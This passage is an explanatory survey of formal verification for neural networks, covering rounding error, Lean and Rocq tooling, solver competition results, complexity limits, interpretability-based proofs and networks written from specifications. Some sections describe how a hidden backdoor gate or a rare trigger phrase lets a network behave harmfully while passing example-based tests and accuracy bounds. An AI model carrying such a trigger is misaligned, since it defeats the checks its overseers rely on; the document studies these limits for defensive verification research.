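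The car's proof has no margin for rounding error. Its four error terms add up to exactly 3, so the bound can fail if rounding pushes the network's deviation even slightly past 1.25. A designer can create a margin by proving a tighter bound over the real numbers. If rounding changes the network's output by at most 0.01, proving that the deviation is below 1.24 is enough. The designer then needs to prove that the 0.01 limit holds for the deployed network, including the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The error can be larger when engineers compress a network to save memory, sometimes to as few as 4 bits per number. Daggitt and colleagues describe verifying such compressed networks as an open problem.

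### One definition for running, training and proving

Rounding is one of several ways the verified network can differ from the one that runs. A typical network starts as a program in the machine-learning library PyTorch. An exporter converts it to the ONNX format, and a solver then converts it again. Either conversion can change a detail, such as how the network treats the edges of an image. If that happens, the certificate covers a different network from the one in use.

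To close this gap, George and colleagues built TorchLean, a Lean library for defining, training, running and verifying neural networks. TorchLean programs look much like PyTorch programs, except that their types include array shapes. TorchLean translates each program into a graph G. Each node is an operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a ReLU, and the connections between nodes carry arrays of numbers.

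The function that the graph represents, written ⟦G⟧, depends on the kind of number one puts in. Consider the graph for y = 3·max(0, x):

| Kind of number | Input | Output | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | x | 3·max(0, x) | Proving theorems |
| 32-bit floating point | 0.5 | 1.5 | Running the network |
| Intervals | [−1, 1] | [0, 3] | Bounding every output at once |

The interval calculation follows the same graph as an ordinary run, but gives a bound that holds for every x between −1 and 1. TorchLean also accepts bounds from outside solvers, but only with a certificate that Lean can check against the graph. Vehicle's exports rely on the solver's answer without such a check.

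George and colleagues represent networks in Lean and can train them there, whereas Daggitt and colleagues consider it infeasible to represent realistic networks in a proof assistant. The disagreement is partly about coverage. PyTorch has about 3,500 operations, and TorchLean's guarantees apply to those that George and colleagues have defined in Lean. They tested TorchLean's checks on examples from robustness and control and on selected problems in the format that VNN-COMP uses. Vehicle's method can use any network that the solver accepts, but it requires trusting the solver.

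TorchLean also has a theorem about training. To adjust the weights, a training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error. Backpropagation does this by going through the graph from the output back to the inputs, combining the derivatives of the individual operations. For y = 3·max(0, x) at x = 2, the multiplication has derivative 3 and the ReLU has derivative 1, so the combined derivative is 3·1 = 3.

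George and colleagues prove that backpropagation is correct for every well-typed graph G made of supported operations, provided that the derivative rule for each operation is correct. Correct here means that backpropagation computes the adjoint of the derivative of ⟦G⟧. The derivative converts a small change in the inputs into the resulting change in the outputs, and the adjoint carries sensitivities from the outputs back to the inputs. The condition on derivative rules can fail even in simple networks, because ReLU has no derivative at 0 and so no rule for it can be correct there. The theorem also does not show that training produces a good network, since training with correct derivatives can still arrive at weights that violate ψ.

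By default, TorchLean runs networks on an ordinary processor. For speed, it can also call routines on a graphics processor (GPU) for matrix multiplication, convolution, normalisation, attention and other operations. These routines are written outside Lean, and George and colleagues explicitly leave them unverified. For example, FlashAttention is a fast method that calculates attention in small blocks. TorchLean's theorems relate its formula to ordinary attention, but they do not cover the GPU code that carries it out. That code may add up numbers in a different order from the graph, and with 100,000,000 and 1, a different order changed the answer from 1 to 0. A theorem about the graph therefore applies to a GPU run only if the GPU's results match the graph's or differ from them by no more than a proven bound.

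## Why proofs about trained weights become too long or too weak

The safety proofs for the car and the drug dispenser both needed a solver to prove a condition ψ for a small trained network. Solvers often fail on larger networks, either because an exact proof involves more cases than a computer can work through or because a quicker proof gives a bound too loose to be useful.

A network with two neurons is enough to see both problems. Suppose it computes

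```
y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)
```

for x between −1 and 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so adding the limits gives y ≤ 2. The true maximum is 1, because y is just the size of x without its sign. The bound is loose because it allows both terms to be 1 at once, which happens for no x. A solver can fix this by splitting the range at 0, since one of the terms is 0 on each side. But every neuron that can fall on either side of 0 may double the number of cases, and 300 such neurons give 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90.

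### What solvers manage

The annual competition VNN-COMP gives the best picture of what solvers can do. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a round in which seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the limits within a set may add up to at most six hours. A tool solves a problem by proving the property or by finding an input that violates it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, first computes quick bounds on a graphics processor, then splits the problem into cases where the bounds are too loose. Its results on six of the sets were:

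| Networks | Weights | Property | Time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rewording keeps the class | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | Advice fits the situation | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny pixel changes keep the class | 100 s | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 photo classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Small pixel changes keep the class | 100 s | 129 of 200 |
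| Tiny ImageNet photo classifier | 3.6 million | Small pixel changes keep the class | 100 s | 175 of 200 |
| VGG-16 photo classifier | 138 million | Changes to some or all pixels keep the class | 6 h for the set | 18 of 18 |

Other sets tested whether a network's output rises with its input, or whether a controller keeps a system within safe limits. In the main track, the winner solved 2,575 of 2,699 problems, or 95%. That figure slightly overstates the technology's abilities, since 1,080 of the problems involve the tiny sentence classifiers. But the organisers of several sets had removed the problems that older methods could already solve.

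A case also counts as solved when the solver refutes the property. The winner did so in 647 of the 1,080 sentence-classifier cases, although the developers had trained these networks to resist rewording. The classifiers detect, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A much larger language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the solver examines only the small network that reads those numbers. A proof therefore covers a box in a 30-dimensional space, and nobody has proved that every rewording of the sentence lands inside the box.

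A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to prove things about it. The winner solved every problem about VGG-16, but only 62.5% of the problems about transformers with less than a thousandth as many weights. Some of the VGG-16 problems let only a single pixel change, which leaves the solver little to check. All of them are local, so each proof covers only one photograph and slightly altered copies of it. One set of control problems requires a proof for the entire range of states, but its networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 weights.

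Language models are far beyond this range. DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model from December 2024, has 671 billion weights, nearly 5,000 times as many as VGG-16. A useful safety property would also have to cover every prompt, not just one prompt and those close to it.

Some of the solvers' proofs were also wrong. The organisers included 50 false properties with hidden counterexamples. The winner found all 50 counterexamples, but the runner-up, NeuralSAT, reported 12 of the false properties as proved, and another tool, CORA, reported 18. Kaulen and colleagues hope eventually to require every solver to supply a proof that others can check.

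### Bounding attention

Attention makes transformers difficult for solvers. An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, but attention also multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. A solver that works with linear bounds has to replace each such product, q·k, with a plane above it and another below it.

If q and k both lie between 0 and 1, then q·k ≤ q and q·k ≤ k, and each inequality gives an upper plane. For q = 0.9 and k = 0.1, the product is 0.09. The first plane gives a limit of 0.9 and the second a limit of 0.1. For other values, the first plane is the better one. The leading earlier method always used the same plane. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, mix the two:

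```
q·k ≤ (1 − α)·q + α·k        for any α from 0 to 1
```

An optimiser like those used to train neural networks then searches for good values of α. Every α in this range gives a valid bound, so a poor search can only weaken the bound.

Liu and colleagues tested this on ten transformers with one to six layers that classify reviews as positive or negative. In each of 1,400 tasks, they measured how far the numbers representing a single word could move while the solver could still prove that the classification stays the same. With six layers, the best version of their method proved distances up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier method did, but the two methods were about equal with one layer. Depth matters because any looseness in one layer's bounds widens the range of inputs that the next layer's bounds must cover.

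This is a clear improvement, but the problem is very small. The models only classify text, and each proof is about one word in one review.

### How hard the general problem is

Faster solvers will handle larger networks, but complexity theory limits what any solver can do for all networks. The basic question is whether some permitted input leads to a forbidden output, where linear inequalities define the permitted inputs and the forbidden outputs. For networks with ReLU activations, Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that this question is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, prove that it is NP-complete even for networks with at most four neurons per layer, as long as the networks can be deep.

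NP-completeness also affects how long proofs must be. A single input that makes a network misbehave is short evidence that the network is unsafe, but a safe network has no such input. Most complexity theorists believe that the classes NP and coNP differ. If so, in every proof system, including Lean's, there are safe networks whose shortest safety proofs grow faster than any fixed power of the network's size.

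A controller or agent runs its network again and again, which can make the question much harder. Bournez and colleagues study a network of width four whose output becomes its next input. The difficulty depends on how the question limits the number of steps:

| Limit on the number of steps | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Written as a row of tally marks | NP-complete |
| Written in binary digits | NEXP-complete |
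| No limit | Undecidable |

The second case is harder because a number with few digits can specify a very long run. NEXP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

The proof turns a network into a Turing machine. It stores the machine's tape as one number in base 4, writing each 0 as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3, so the tape 101 becomes 0.313. A fixed number of passes through the network carries out one step of the machine, so checking whether the network ever reaches a forbidden state is equivalent to checking whether the machine halts. The construction needs numbers with unlimited digits, which real hardware can't store. The proof about the car avoided the problem in another way, by finding an invariant that covers any number of steps at once.

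*Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) shows that deciding whether a given transformer accepts any text at all is EXPSPACE-complete, so any general method needs memory that grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. This is a safety question if "accepts" stands for "does the forbidden thing". Deciding whether two transformers accept exactly the same texts is just as hard. Both results are for transformers with unique hard attention, in which each position looks only at the single position that matches it best, whereas real language models blend information from many positions. The results also hold for such transformers with fixed precision, meaning that the number of digits doesn't grow with the text.

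This is because a small transformer can reject every text that isn't enormously long. Bergsträßer and colleagues construct one that accepts only the complete record of a counting machine, written out row by row. The transformer uses attention to compare each cell with the same column in the previous row, which lets it check every step. The record must have at least 2^(2^n) rows, while the transformer's size grows only polynomially in n. That minimum is 65,536 rows for n = 4 and a 309-digit number for n = 10.

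No user will ever type such a text. If a model reads only a limited number of words, a computer can check any suspected violation by running the model once, and for limits of ordinary size the problem is in NP again. Removing the limit on precision makes verification harder. Bergsträßer and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Marco Sälzer and colleagues that verification is undecidable for transformers with ordinary softmax attention and no position encodings if their numbers can have any finite number of digits.

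All of these theorems are about methods that must work for every network. Like Rice's theorem, they leave open whether one particular network has a short proof. If the last layer of a network multiplies everything by 0, a one-line proof bounds its output, however many weights come before. Training also doesn't normally produce counting machines. But the theorems don't show that trained networks are among the easy cases.

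Lower bounds that rest only on the Exponential Time Hypothesis have lost their support. Computer scientists had long used this hypothesis, which held that solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, to argue that problems are hard. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted it with a Lean-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The NP-completeness, EXPSPACE-completeness and undecidability results don't depend on the hypothesis, so they stand. P versus NP remains open.

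### Shorter proofs through understanding

People are more likely to find a short proof about a particular network if they know how it works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights which algorithm it has learned.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from different random starting weights, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. Each transformer has a single layer with one attention head. There are 64^4 possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, few enough to try them all and compare every proof with the actual results. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of inputs.

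A proof in this experiment has two parts. The first is a program `C` that computes a number from the weights. The second is a theorem that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. In Lean's notation, the theorem would look like this:

```lean
theorem valid : ∀ w : Weights, C w ≤ accuracy w
```

Someone proves the theorem once, for all weights. Running `C` on one network's weights then gives a guarantee for that network, and the number of arithmetic operations in the run counts as the proof's length. A program that always returns 0 satisfies the theorem without doing any arithmetic, but its guarantee is useless. Trying every input gives the exact accuracy but takes a huge number of operations. Most of the 102 strategies that Gross and colleagues devised fall between these extremes.

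To find proof strategies that need less computation, the researchers first worked out how the networks solve the task. A network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to. If the input contains 50 and 48, the 50 gets nearly 12 times as much attention as the 48, so it dominates the output.

One shortcut relies on how attention mixes the contributions of the numbers it reads. If a network is right when the less important positions all hold one number, and also when they all hold another, it is right when they hold a mixture of the two. Checking inputs such as 7, 7, 50, 48 and 12, 12, 50, 48 therefore also covers 7, 12, 50, 48. The proof then only has to consider inputs with at most three different numbers, which makes it about four million times shorter.

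Even this strategy would be too expensive for a language model. Its cost grows with the cube of the vocabulary, and a vocabulary of 100,000 words gives 10^15 combinations, even before anyone adds a second layer. The remaining strategies therefore look at parts of the calculation separately and assume the worst about each. The table shows the average accuracy that some of the strategies could prove:

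| Strategy | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Bound parts of the calculation separately | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, without regrouping sums | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Also replace two matrix products with cheap approximations | 2^21 | 28.3% |

Regrouping sums doubled the proved accuracy with almost no extra computation, and a small example shows why. Suppose a proof needs a lower limit for A + B in two situations. In the first, A is 0 and B is between 9 and 11. In the second, A is 10 and B is between −1 and 1. The sum is never below 9, but adding the lowest value of A to the lowest value of B gives a limit of 0 + (−1) = −1. The proof can instead move the average of B in each situation over to A. Then A is 10 in both situations, what remains of B is between −1 and 1, and the limit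 is 10 − 1 = 9. This works only if B varies little within each situation, and studying the network showed which quantities behave that way.

The experiment supports the idea that understanding a network shortens proofs about it. Among strategies that rely on a simplified description of the attention scores, the bound also tended to be tighter for networks that the description fitted better. But reducing the proof from 2^25 to 2^21 operations lowered the proved accuracy by 25 percentage points, although the networks' actual accuracy was nearly perfect.

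### Small errors that add up

Much of this loss comes from small parts of the model that nobody can explain. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices together. In the product, one pattern, "larger numbers get more attention", is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. Multiplying out the matrices takes a lot of computation, so Gross and colleagues also tried simplifying each matrix first. Each simplification introduced only a small error, but a proof has to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting error limit was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy bound worthless.

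Depth makes this worse. If each layer can enlarge an error by 10%, a hundred layers can enlarge it by a factor of nearly 14,000. Newhouse and colleagues' rate bound of 10^264 grew in the same way. In a real network, many errors cancel, but a proof can use this only if it shows why they cancel.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why errors cancel. The errors may just be unrelated, so that they even out like the results of many coin tosses. The researchers suggest that future work could replace worst-case limits with estimates of what typically happens. Such estimates might scale much better, but they would not be proofs, and attackers look for atypical inputs.

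The guarantees in this experiment concern average accuracy, so they are already weaker than most safety arguments need. A proved accuracy of 95.31% allows up to about 790,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, and the proof doesn't identify which inputs those are. The networks also lack the layers of ordinary neurons that make up much of a language model.

### Why examples cannot replace the proof

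In principle, checking a model's answers on a well-chosen set of examples can replace a difficult proof about its weights. If an architecture can compute only a limited range of functions, a few examples may rule out all but one.

*Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) shows that certification from examples is fragile. It starts with circuits of threshold gates, which output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a limit. For some functions that such a circuit can compute, the number of examples needed for certification grows only polynomially with the length of the input. If the architecture allows one more gate, every one of these functions needs exponentially many examples.

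The extra gate can act as a back door that recognises one pattern in t chosen input bits and overrides the answer whenever that pattern appears. Each of the 2^t possible patterns gives a different faulty circuit. An example contains only one of the patterns, so it can expose only one of these circuits. Ruling them all out takes at least 2^t examples, which is about a trillion for t = 40. In a simplified transformer, adding one attention head to the last layer and six numbers at each position has the same effect.

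Allowing a few mistakes hardly helps, because the number of examples still grows exponentially with the input length if the number of allowed mistakes grows only polynomially. Allowing a fixed percentage of mistakes does make the task manageable, but a 1% error rate across all 100-bit inputs is about 10^28 mistakes.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also looked for such faults in networks that nobody had tampered with. They trained 150 transformers for each of three number lengths to recognise whether a sum of two binary numbers is correct. None made a mistake in checks based on up to 20,000 pairs of numbers. On new pairs, 1 of the networks for 8-bit numbers made mistakes, as did 10 of those for 10-bit numbers and 44 of those for 12-bit numbers. The 10 faulty networks for 10-bit numbers never failed on the same input. A tester picking examples at random would need 3,010,601 of them, about 96%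 of the test set, to have a 95% chance of exposing all 10.

The theorem assumes that training could produce any function the architecture can compute. Training may avoid most of the faulty ones, and Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave this question open. The theorem also applies only to testers who see nothing but inputs and outputs. Someone who can read the weights might find the extra gate directly, which brings the problem back to proofs about weights.

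### Properties without a formula

Solvers and compact proofs both need a formula ψ to prove. For the task of finding the largest of four numbers, ψ fits on one line. Bollig (2026) points out in *Verification of Neural Networks* that this is unusual. It is extremely hard to write a formula for when a picture shows a dog, and if people could do it, "we probably would not need a neural network anymore". Robustness and fairness are easier to state because they only compare a network's answers with each other. For example, a formula can require the same answer for two nearly identical pictures without defining what a dog is.

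Honesty is harder to define than a dog because it depends on whether speakers believe what they say, and their answers alone don't reveal that. A person who says something false may be mistaken, and a badly informed liar may tell the truth by accident. If two networks give the same answer to every question, but one of them internally represents some of its answers as false, any formula about inputs and outputs is true of both or of neither. A formula for honesty would have to refer to the numbers inside the network and specify which of them amount to a belief. Nobody has written one, so even a solver that could handle a trillion weights couldn't prove that a network is honest.

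## Verified training code and weights written from a specification

Nobody chooses the weights of a trained network one by one, which is partly why proofs about them come out so long or so weak. A designer could instead prove something about the program that produces the weights. In Lean, the ideal theorem would look like this:

```lean
theorem trained_well : ∀ data : TrainingSet, P (net (train data))
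```

A single proof about `train` would guarantee that every network it produces has the property P. Researchers have been verifying training programs since at least 2017, but the theorems they have proved are weaker than this.

### Correct gradients

A training program uses the gradient, the derivatives that backpropagation computes, to adjust the weights and reduce the network's error on the training examples. Mistakes in this code are hard to notice because noisy data or poor settings can also make a network train badly. Selsam, Liang and Dill built a training system, Certigrad, in an early version of Lean to rule out such mistakes (*Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, 2017).

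They illustrate the method with the function log(1 + exp x). Suppose a programmer writes its derivative as 1/(1 + exp x) and tries to prove this correct. Lean simplifies the claim until this is left:

```
1 / (1 + exp x) = exp x / (1 + exp x)
```

Both sides equal 0.5 at x = 0, so a test at 0 would pass, but at x = 2 they are about 0.12 and 0.88, so the proof cannot succeed. The right-hand side is the formula the programmer should have written.

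Certigrad's main theorem covers networks that make random choices during training. The computed gradient then varies from run to run, and the theorem is that it is right on average:

```
average of (computed gradient) = gradient of (average cost)
```

Selsam and colleagues started with a placeholder program that always returned zero and used the failing proof to work out what to write. They then wrote a faster version and found two mistakes in a short piece of code while proving it correct. Certigrad trained a model of handwritten digits as well as Google's TensorFlow did, but took 7% longer for each pass through the data.

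The theorem is about real numbers, while the program runs on floating-point numbers and uses an unverified library for matrix arithmetic. Selsam and colleagues also assumed the background mathematics as axioms, which is risky. For example, the harmless-looking axiom that x/x = 1 for every x lets one prove that 0 = 1 by taking x = 0. Their first axioms left out some necessary conditions, and fixing them added two preconditions to the theorem but didn't change the program. George and colleagues later proved a theorem of the same kind about backpropagation in TorchLean.

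Correct gradients lead training towards a lower loss, whatever the loss measures. The theorem holds equally whether a developer's loss function favors honest answers or flattery. Rare faults like those Back de Luca and Fountoulakis found in their trained transformers can also appear even if every gradient was exact.

### Convergence to the best policy

A training program can compute every step correctly and still never arrive at a good policy. Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues (2020), in *CertRL*, used Rocq to prove that two classic reinforcement learning algorithms converge to an optimal policy. One of them, value iteration, keeps an estimate V(s) of how much reward an agent can expect from each state s. It repeatedly replaces every estimate with

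```
V(s) ← max over a of the average of (reward + γ · V(s′))
```

Here a is an action, s′ is the state that follows, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Each update multiplies the largest error in V by at most γ. If γ = 0.9, a hundred updates shrink the largest error to less than 0.003% of its initial size, so the estimates approach the true values wherever they started.

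The example is a turtle on a grid of 25 squares. It earns 1 point for a star and 2 for reaching the green square, and loses 10 on a red square. A quarter of the time, it moves opposite to the direction it chose.

"Optimal" means the highest expected reward, so an optimal policy can still enter red squares. A turtle that tries to step directly away from a neighbouring red square still lands on it a quarter of the time. If the green square were worth 100 points, the best policy might even take the turtle through a red one. The proof also assumes that there are finitely many states and that the algorithm is given every reward and probability. An agent that deals with people has neither the probabilities nor a complete list of states.

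### Accuracy on average

Good results on training examples may not carry over to new ones. For a system named MLCert, Bagnall and Stewart (2019), in *Certifying the True Error*, proved a limit on this gap in Rocq. If there are N possible networks and m training examples, then

```
Pr[true accuracy + ε < training accuracy] ≤ N · exp(−2·ε²·m)
```

"True accuracy" is the average accuracy over all the inputs that the examples were drawn from. The factor N appears because training picks one of N networks, and a larger N makes it more likely that some network fits the examples by chance. The theorem holds however training picks the network, so it covers networks trained in TensorFlow.

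Bagnall and Stewart trained two small networks to read handwritten digits, using 240,000 examples, and allowed the guarantee a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong:

| Bits per weight | Training accuracy | Guaranteed from training data | Guaranteed from 40,000 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.5% | 77% | 91% |
| 16 | 95.8% | 53% | 94% |

Using more bits per weight increases the number of possible networks, N, which weakens the guarantee from training data. The test images give a stronger guarantee because the network was fixed before they were used, so N is 1. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, at eight bits per weight, reducing ε to 0.1 with training data would take about 190 trillion independent examples.

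Even a tight bound of this kind permits a disaster on a rare input. Suppose one input in a million contains a certain phrase, and the network always does something harmful in response. This lowers its true accuracy by 0.0001 percentage points, while the margin ε in the test-data column is 1.6 percentage points. A random set of 40,000 test inputs would probably not contain the phrase. The bound also assumes that nobody tampered with the examples and that the inputs the network receives in use resemble them.

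MLCert could only handle a finite number of possible networks. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) removes that limit by replacing the count N with a measure of how well the available functions can match random plus and minus signs. A collection of functions that can match noise can also fit a training set by luck. The paper applies this measure to linear predictors, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. If the input and weight vectors both have length at most 1, then 10,000 examples are enough to estimate the average output of every such predictor to within about 0.05, with 99% confidence, however many weights there are.

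*AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) formalises sharper tools in about 30,000 lines of Lean and applies them to least-squares regression. People planned the proofs and the AI agent Claude Code wrote them, in about 500 hours of supervised work. Sonoda and colleagues had spent more than two years on their project, mostly writing proofs by hand.

Formalising these arguments also exposes assumptions that textbooks skip. Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps*, proved in Lean that a program can learn a single threshold from examples. According to Sonoda and colleagues, even this simple case involved subtle questions about which events have a well-defined probability. Gupta (2026), in *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning*, shows that a standard proof of learnability needs less regularity than recent work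 had assumed. The theorem now covers more cases, but its guarantee is still about average error.

Useful error bounds for deep networks are scarce even on paper. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes the usual ones as typically vacuous, impossible to compute or restricted to special cases. Its alternative is to train a second, simpler model that has a good bound and measure how often the two models disagree on unlabelled data. If the simpler model is wrong at most 5% of the time and the two disagree at most 2% of the time, the deep network is wrong at most 7% of the time. The paper's experiments apply this method to two standard image collections.

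### Training towards a specification

None of these theorems mentions a property such as staying within a speed limit. A developer can add one as Vehicle does, by turning it into part of the cost. Researchers call the rules for this translation a differentiable logic. In the logic DL2, the condition a ≤ b becomes max(a − b, 0), which is 0 if the condition holds and otherwise measures how badly it fails. "And" becomes addition. For the car in the crosswind, whose controller had to stay within 1.25 of a formula, a deviation of δ costs

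```
max(δ − 1.25, 0) + max(−1.25 − δ, 0)
```

A deviation of 0.3 costs nothing and a deviation of 1.4 costs 0.15, so training pushes the second one down.

No translation of "and" into a training loss can reward all partial progress, ignore repetition and give the same result however the conditions are grouped. Suppose a network breaks one condition by 3 and another by 2. If the loss is the largest violation, it stays at 3 when training reduces the smaller violation to 1. If the loss is the sum of the violations, it falls from 5 to 4, but a condition written twice counts double. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) recount this result in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* and compare six differentiable logics in Rocq. They use dependent types to reject any formula that the chosen logic doesn't support. They also found and fixed errors in the earlier literature.

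Affeldt and colleagues' proofs are about the logics, so they help a developer choose a loss function that represents the property faithfully. The proofs don't show that a trained network has the property, and Affeldt and colleagues treat verification as a separate task. Training may stop before the loss reaches 0, and even a loss of 0 covers only the sampled inputs, so a solver still has to check the trained network, as with Vehicle.

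### Writing the weights directly

If a rule is known exactly, a network can be built to follow it without training. For two inputs a and b that are each 0 or 1, the neuron max(0, a + b − 1) returns 1 only if both are 1. Someone who understands a rule can build a whole network from such neurons. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had a language model do this by turning a rule in plain language into a Python program that set every weight of a small network, without training data. The researchers then tried to prove that each network follows its rule exactly.

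They certified 12 of 15 networks, including these:

| Rule | Inputs covered | How the check covers them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic and logic | 327,680 | Evaluates every input | 4.5 s |
| Network routing | 2^32 addresses | Evaluates all patterns of the 20 bits that matter | 23 s |
| Is the king in check? | All boards with at most one piece per square, one white king and the kings apart | A solver proves each king position | 63 s |
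| Valid Sudoku solution | 9^81 filled grids | Compares the weights with a pattern proved correct | under 1 s |
| Card-number checksum | 10^16 numbers | Follows 145 states | 0.1 s |

One of the 12 needed a correction first. The language model had written a 4 instead of a 5 in the network that calculates the day of the week, so the answer was wrong by one day for every date from 1600 to 2399. Of the other three networks, one calculates income tax to within $1.90, and two interpret noisy signals, a task with no exact answer.

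### When running a network proves something

Because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition, trying every input would normally prove only that the network works with one order. Bhattacharjee and colleagues remove this problem with a simple condition. For a neuron with inputs x₁, x₂, …, weights w₁, w₂, … and a constant b, they require

```
|w₁·x₁| + |w₂·x₂| + … + |b| ≤ 2^24
```

A 32-bit floating-point number can store every whole number up to 2^24 = 16,777,216 exactly. Suppose a neuron adds 12, −10 and 1. The sizes of these terms add up to 23, so every intermediate sum lies between −23 and 23 in any order. No step needs rounding, so every order gives exactly 3. The same holds for fractions such as 3/4 if we count them in quarters.

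If every neuron meets the condition for every permitted input, the network computes exactly the same function in 32-bit arithmetic as in exact arithmetic. Checking every input is then a proof, and so is any shorter check that uses whole-number arithmetic. The rounding back door built from 100,000,000 + 1 fails the condition because its terms are far above the limit.

The network that reads Roman numerals needs a different argument because it uses weights such as 0.01, which have no exact binary form. The network's total error is at most 0.0088, and changing its answer would take an error of 0.5. The theorem also requires the hardware to use full 32-bit arithmetic, so it does not apply if the software switches to a shorter number format for speed, as machine-learning software often does.

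### Ten quadrillion card numbers

The checksum network decides whether a 16-digit card number is valid under the Luhn check. This rule doubles every other digit, starting with the first. If doubling gives a two-digit number, its digits are added together, so 7 becomes 14 and then 5. The card number is valid if the 16 resulting digits add up to a multiple of 10.

Running the network on all 10^16 numbers at a billion per second would take almost four months. The certifier instead processes the digits one at a time and records what they have contributed so far to the network's neurons. If a number begins with 14, its first two digits contribute 2 + 4 = 6, and if it begins with 30, they contribute 6 + 0 = 6. The same remaining digits then produce the same result in both cases, so the certifier merges the two and checks each continuation only once. After 16 digits, each contributing between 0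 and 9, the total is between 0 and 144, and the certifier confirms that the network gives the right answer for each of these 145 totals.

The shortcut works because the language model built the network around the running total. A trained network would probably respond slightly differently to 14 and 30, so nothing would merge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say their proofs take little computation because the weights are small whole numbers or simple fractions and few neurons are active, so the networks can reach very few different states.

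### A network that is exact up to 4,096

The shortest-path network works on a map of places joined by roads with lengths from 1 to 5. Each place v stores a closeness c(v), which starts at 4,096 for the starting point and 0 everywhere else. In every round, each place compares its own value with those of its neighbours u, less the length of the road between them:

```
c(v) ← max(c(v), c(u) − length(u, v))
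```

If the first road has length 5 and the next has length 3, the closeness values become 4,091 and 4,088. The network subtracts each from 4,096 and outputs distances of 5 and 8.

The certifier checked this update for all roughly 17 million possible pairs of values. Induction on the number of rounds then extends the result to maps of any size. The induction also shows that the network fails on distances above 4,096, which it outputs as 4,096 because closeness cannot fall below 0.

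On a chain of roads that each have length 5, the network correctly gives the distance to the 819th place as 4,095, but it gives 4,096 for the 820th, which is at distance 4,100. Bhattacharjee and colleagues predicted this failure, including where it would occur, before they ran the network. The network had passed every earlier test, all on maps with up to 200 places, where no distance can exceed 995. It fails without warning, so a program that uses it should treat an answer of 4,096 as "too far to tell".

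They also measured how often testing misses a fault by changing single weights in their networks and running each altered network on 20,000 random inputs. The tests missed 42 of the 567 changes that made a network wrong, while the certifiers caught all of them.

### New rules, and the same rules learned from examples

The first 15 rules are well known, so the language model might have been recalling a published construction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore generated 30 new rules with random details: check-digit schemes, routing tables, invented calendars and tax schedules. A fresh session of Claude Opus 5.5 wrote each network without being allowed to test it. The researchers certified 25 of the first submissions as exact. The other five were the tax schedules, which were off by at most 11 cents at any whole-dollar income up to $2 million. A smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B, met the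 same standards on 23 of the 30 rules, and on 25 when it had more time to think and could run its code.

This is strong evidence that language models can now do this reliably for simple rules. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of rules, because the new rules belong to familiar families and the prompt hinted at a method.

Ordinary training on the same architectures often failed. After about 10 million examples, the checksum networks were still guessing, with 49% to 51% of their answers correct. If 15 of the 16 digits are known, exactly one of the ten possible values for the last digit makes the number valid, so no smaller group of digits offers any clue. Gradients can be perfectly correct and still have almost nothing to follow. (Training did learn to check Sudoku grids, with no errors in the tests.)

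The calendar networks were trained on dates from 1900 to 2099. The chosen settings gave about 100% accuracy on other dates from those two centuries, but the final networks got 7% to 15% right on dates from the remaining centuries, where random guessing would get 14%. A bound like MLCert's could correctly certify such a network as highly accurate, because the bound covers only dates from the same period as the training examples.

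### When the program is simpler

The checksum network has 31,298 weights. The same rule takes a few lines of Lean:

```lean
def twice (d : Nat) : Nat := if d < 5 then 2 * d else 2 * d - 9

def total : List Nat → Nat
  | a :: b :: rest => twice a + b + total rest
  | _ => 0

def valid (digits : List Nat) : Bool := total digits % 10 == 0
```

Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that for a standalone rule, "the program itself is simpler". They see uses for written networks on chips that run only neural networks, in models that combine learned and exact parts, and as test cases for researchers who need a network whose algorithm they already know.

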